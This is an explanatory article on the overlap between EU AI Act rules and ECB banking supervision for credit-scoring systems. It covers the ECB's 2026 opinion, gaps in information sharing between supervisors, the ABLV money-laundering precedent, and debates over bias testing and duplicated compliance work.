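The European Central Bank (2026) warned of such conflicts in opinion CON/2026/10, issued on its own initiative on 13 March. It expected that the two supervisors would usually assess a model at different times, and acknowledged that exchanging information would not fully resolve the conflict because their requirements may differ. In the Irish example, though, the two supervisors could at least have discussed the address in March, six months before the order to stop using it.

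The AI Act exempts scoring systems already in use when its high-risk rules start, unless they later undergo a major redesign. If the ECB demands such a redesign to make a system's predictions more accurate, a bank that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to resist.

### What the ECB asked for

In the same opinion, the European Central Bank (ECB) stated that it does not have to apply the AI Act in its supervision. Market surveillance authorities are responsible for checking whether systems comply, finding breaches and enforcing the law. The ECB welcomed the rule that lets banks meet some AI Act duties through banking law, but pointed out that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" pursue breaches of the AI Act.

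Information currently flows only from market surveillance authorities to the ECB. The second part of Article 74(7), in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 74*, says that the authorities responsible for banks in the ECB's supervisory system "should report, without delay" anything that may interest the ECB as supervisor. The ECB wanted "shall", the usual word for a duty in EU law. It also wanted the provision to clearly cover authorities that don't supervise banks, since a country may put a different authority in charge of credit scoring, and to have market surveillance authorities inform national banking supervisors too.

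Sharing information in the other direction, from banking supervisors to market surveillance authorities, is harder because banking supervisors may share confidential information only where EU law explicitly allows it. In a document attached to the opinion, the European Central Bank (2026) explained that Article 74 gives it no such permission and that Article 78, on confidentiality, does not list it among the authorities that may exchange information. Market surveillance authorities may therefore have to repeat investigations that the ECB has already done, and banks may have to answer the same questions twice.

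The document contained five amendments to the AI Act. None of them is in the Digital Omnibus that the European Union adopted in July 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | What the ECB proposed | What the final Omnibus did |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 | State that the Act does not affect the powers of banking supervisors | Added a paragraph on AI in regulated products instead |
| Article 40 | State that technical standards are voluntary and do not limit the ECB's supervision | Called for standards that help companies comply with product laws as well |
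| Article 74(7) | Require reports to the ECB and national banking supervisors, and let them send confidential information back | No change |
| Article 96 | Let the three European Supervisory Authorities contribute to guidelines on financial firms | Changed other parts of the article |
| Annex III | Exempt credit scoring based only on linear or logistic regression under human supervision | No change |

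The legislators left out the third proposal, which was the most important, without explaining why in the recitals. They did require market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights to cooperate closely and exchange information. An Irish equality body and the Central Bank of Ireland can therefore work together on the address problem, but the ECB still can't send either of them its findings on the model.

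Staff of the Central Bank of Ireland also work in the ECB's joint supervisory teams, so some of them may know the scoring system well. This may make the gap in Ireland look smaller than it is. The same secrecy rules apply to what they learn in those teams, and the ECB wanted its proposed legal basis to cover authorities that do both jobs.

The Central Bank of Ireland can still demand the system's documentation and test data from the bank. But without information from the ECB, it may not know which of the bank's many systems to examine first.

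### Simple formulas and unfair results

The ECB's proposal on regression would have taken many older scoring systems out of the high-risk category. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum, *z*, into a probability, *p*. With invented weights, a bank might calculate the risk of default like this:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

*z* = −4 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 0.03 × (percentage of income spent on debts)

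An applicant who spends 40% of their income on debts and has missed no payments has a *z* of −2.8 and a 5.7% risk of default. With two missed payments, *z* is −1.2 and the risk is 23%. The bank can tell the applicant exactly how much the missed payments raised the risk. The European Central Bank argued that the AI Act's stricter rules are meant for opaque systems, and that banking supervisors already examine simpler systems like this one closely.

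This argument is good on explanations but weaker on fairness. A bank could add the applicant's district to the formula and refuse the same 1,000 people. The bias would be easier to find, but somebody would still have to look for it, and the ECB mainly checks whether the predictions are accurate.

The proposal was also slightly inconsistent, because its explanation mentioned decision trees (a series of yes-or-no questions) but the proposed wording did not. The Commission could still use its guidelines to clarify which methods count as AI, without changing the law.

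### ABLV and the agreement of 2019

ABLV was small by European standards, but the ECB supervised it directly because it was one of Latvia's three most significant banks. Many of its customers were foreign companies with owners in Russia and other former Soviet countries. The ECB checked whether the bank was sound, while Latvia's Financial and Capital Market Commission checked its controls against money laundering. The Latvian authority fined ABLV about €3 million in 2016.

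On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of making money laundering a pillar of its business and proposed to cut it off from American banks. ABLV soon had trouble obtaining dollars, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Within a week, the Latvian authority stopped the bank's payments on the ECB's instructions. On 23 February the ECB declared that ABLV was failing or likely to fail, because it might be unable to pay its depositors.

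An American agency had set off the failure of a bank that the ECB supervised directly. The ECB had no power to investigate the money laundering, but it could respond to the consequences for the bank's soundness. Britain's FSA had similarly had to act on its doubts about Landsbanki by demanding cash.

The ECB lacked some information about ABLV, but it had reason to worry about the bank's controls. The Latvian authority had fined the bank publicly and, as the national banking supervisor, was also the ECB's partner in supervising it. The ECB's other problem was that it depended on another authority to find out how bad the controls were and to correct them.

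EU legislators began with information sharing. A directive of May 2018 required the ECB and the national authorities that supervise banks' money laundering controls to agree by 10 January 2019 on how to exchange information. They signed the agreement on time. Under it, a national authority can report serious weaknesses in a bank's controls to the ECB, and the ECB can pass on relevant findings from its inspections. In 2019 another directive amended banking law to add a general duty to cooperate, which also covers the national units that collect reports of suspicious payments.

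The European Court of Auditors' figures showed that national authorities then took almost a year to start contributing to the ECB's annual assessments of large banks. This suggests that the exchange needed a routine and people to run it, as well as legal permission. The auditors' count of exchanges does not show whether the ECB acted earlier on any bank as a result. The EU later also changed the mandate by creating AMLA to supervise the riskiest firms directly.

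The AI Act already provides for the specialist authority to share information with the ECB, which is the direction that mattered most for ABLV. It has no provision for the ECB to share information with the specialist authority. That direction probably matters more for loan applicants, because the ECB's teams may know a scoring system well long before anyone complains about it.

Unfair credit scoring is also unlikely to make a bank fail within ten days, so legislators may feel less urgency than they did after ABLV. If they adopt the ECB's proposal, the 2019 agreement suggests also specifying when the authorities exchange information. The ECB could, for example, inform the market surveillance authority whenever it starts reviewing an internal model that a bank also uses to score individuals.

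### A burden for banks or a protection for applicants

Banks can reasonably complain that they have to prove similar things twice. The EBA compared the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring with EU banking and payments law and told the Commission that this law already addresses key requirements, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. The EBA found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules, though it expected that banks would need some effort to combine them. The conflict over the address could still arise, because two supervisors can reach different conclusions about one system even when the laws they apply are compatible.

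The European Parliament took up the banks' concerns in *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*, a non-binding resolution adopted on 25 November 2025 by 426 votes to 182, with 39 abstentions. The resolution supports giving financial supervisors the oversight of high-risk AI in finance, but warns that overlapping rules, too little guidance and different interpretations by supervisors create costs and legal uncertainty. It considers existing financial law "mainly sufficient" for AI as firms use it now, and asks the Commission for practical guidance rather than more legislation.

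The same resolution acknowledges that poor data can lead to discrimination and that opaque models can exclude vulnerable customers. Existing rules do not always prevent these harms. Linklaters reports that the ECB found only a few banks applying data management standards effectively and adapting them to AI models.

The main argument for separate rules is that banking supervision is meant to keep banks sound. In the Irish example, the bank lost some interest by refusing the 940 reliable applicants, but this made it no less sound. A prudential supervisor therefore has little reason to object, even if it does its job well.

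Since November 2026, EU consumer credit law has also entitled applicants to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. These rights help someone who suspects a mistake, but they are less useful against a pattern across many decisions, because a refused applicant sees only their own result. The AI Act requires the bank to look for such patterns before it uses the system.

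The duplication is therefore mostly in the paperwork. A bank could prepare one file on its data, tests and known weaknesses and give it to both supervisors, who would judge it for different purposes. That would address much of the banks' complaint without removing the check for discrimination. It would help small banks most, since they have fewer staff to prepare separate files.

The delay to the high-risk rules gives supervisors time to agree on such a file, but until December 2027 the AI Act does not require any bank to test its credit scoring for bias. The EU's data protection bodies expressed concern about the delay's effect on oversight and protection, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*.
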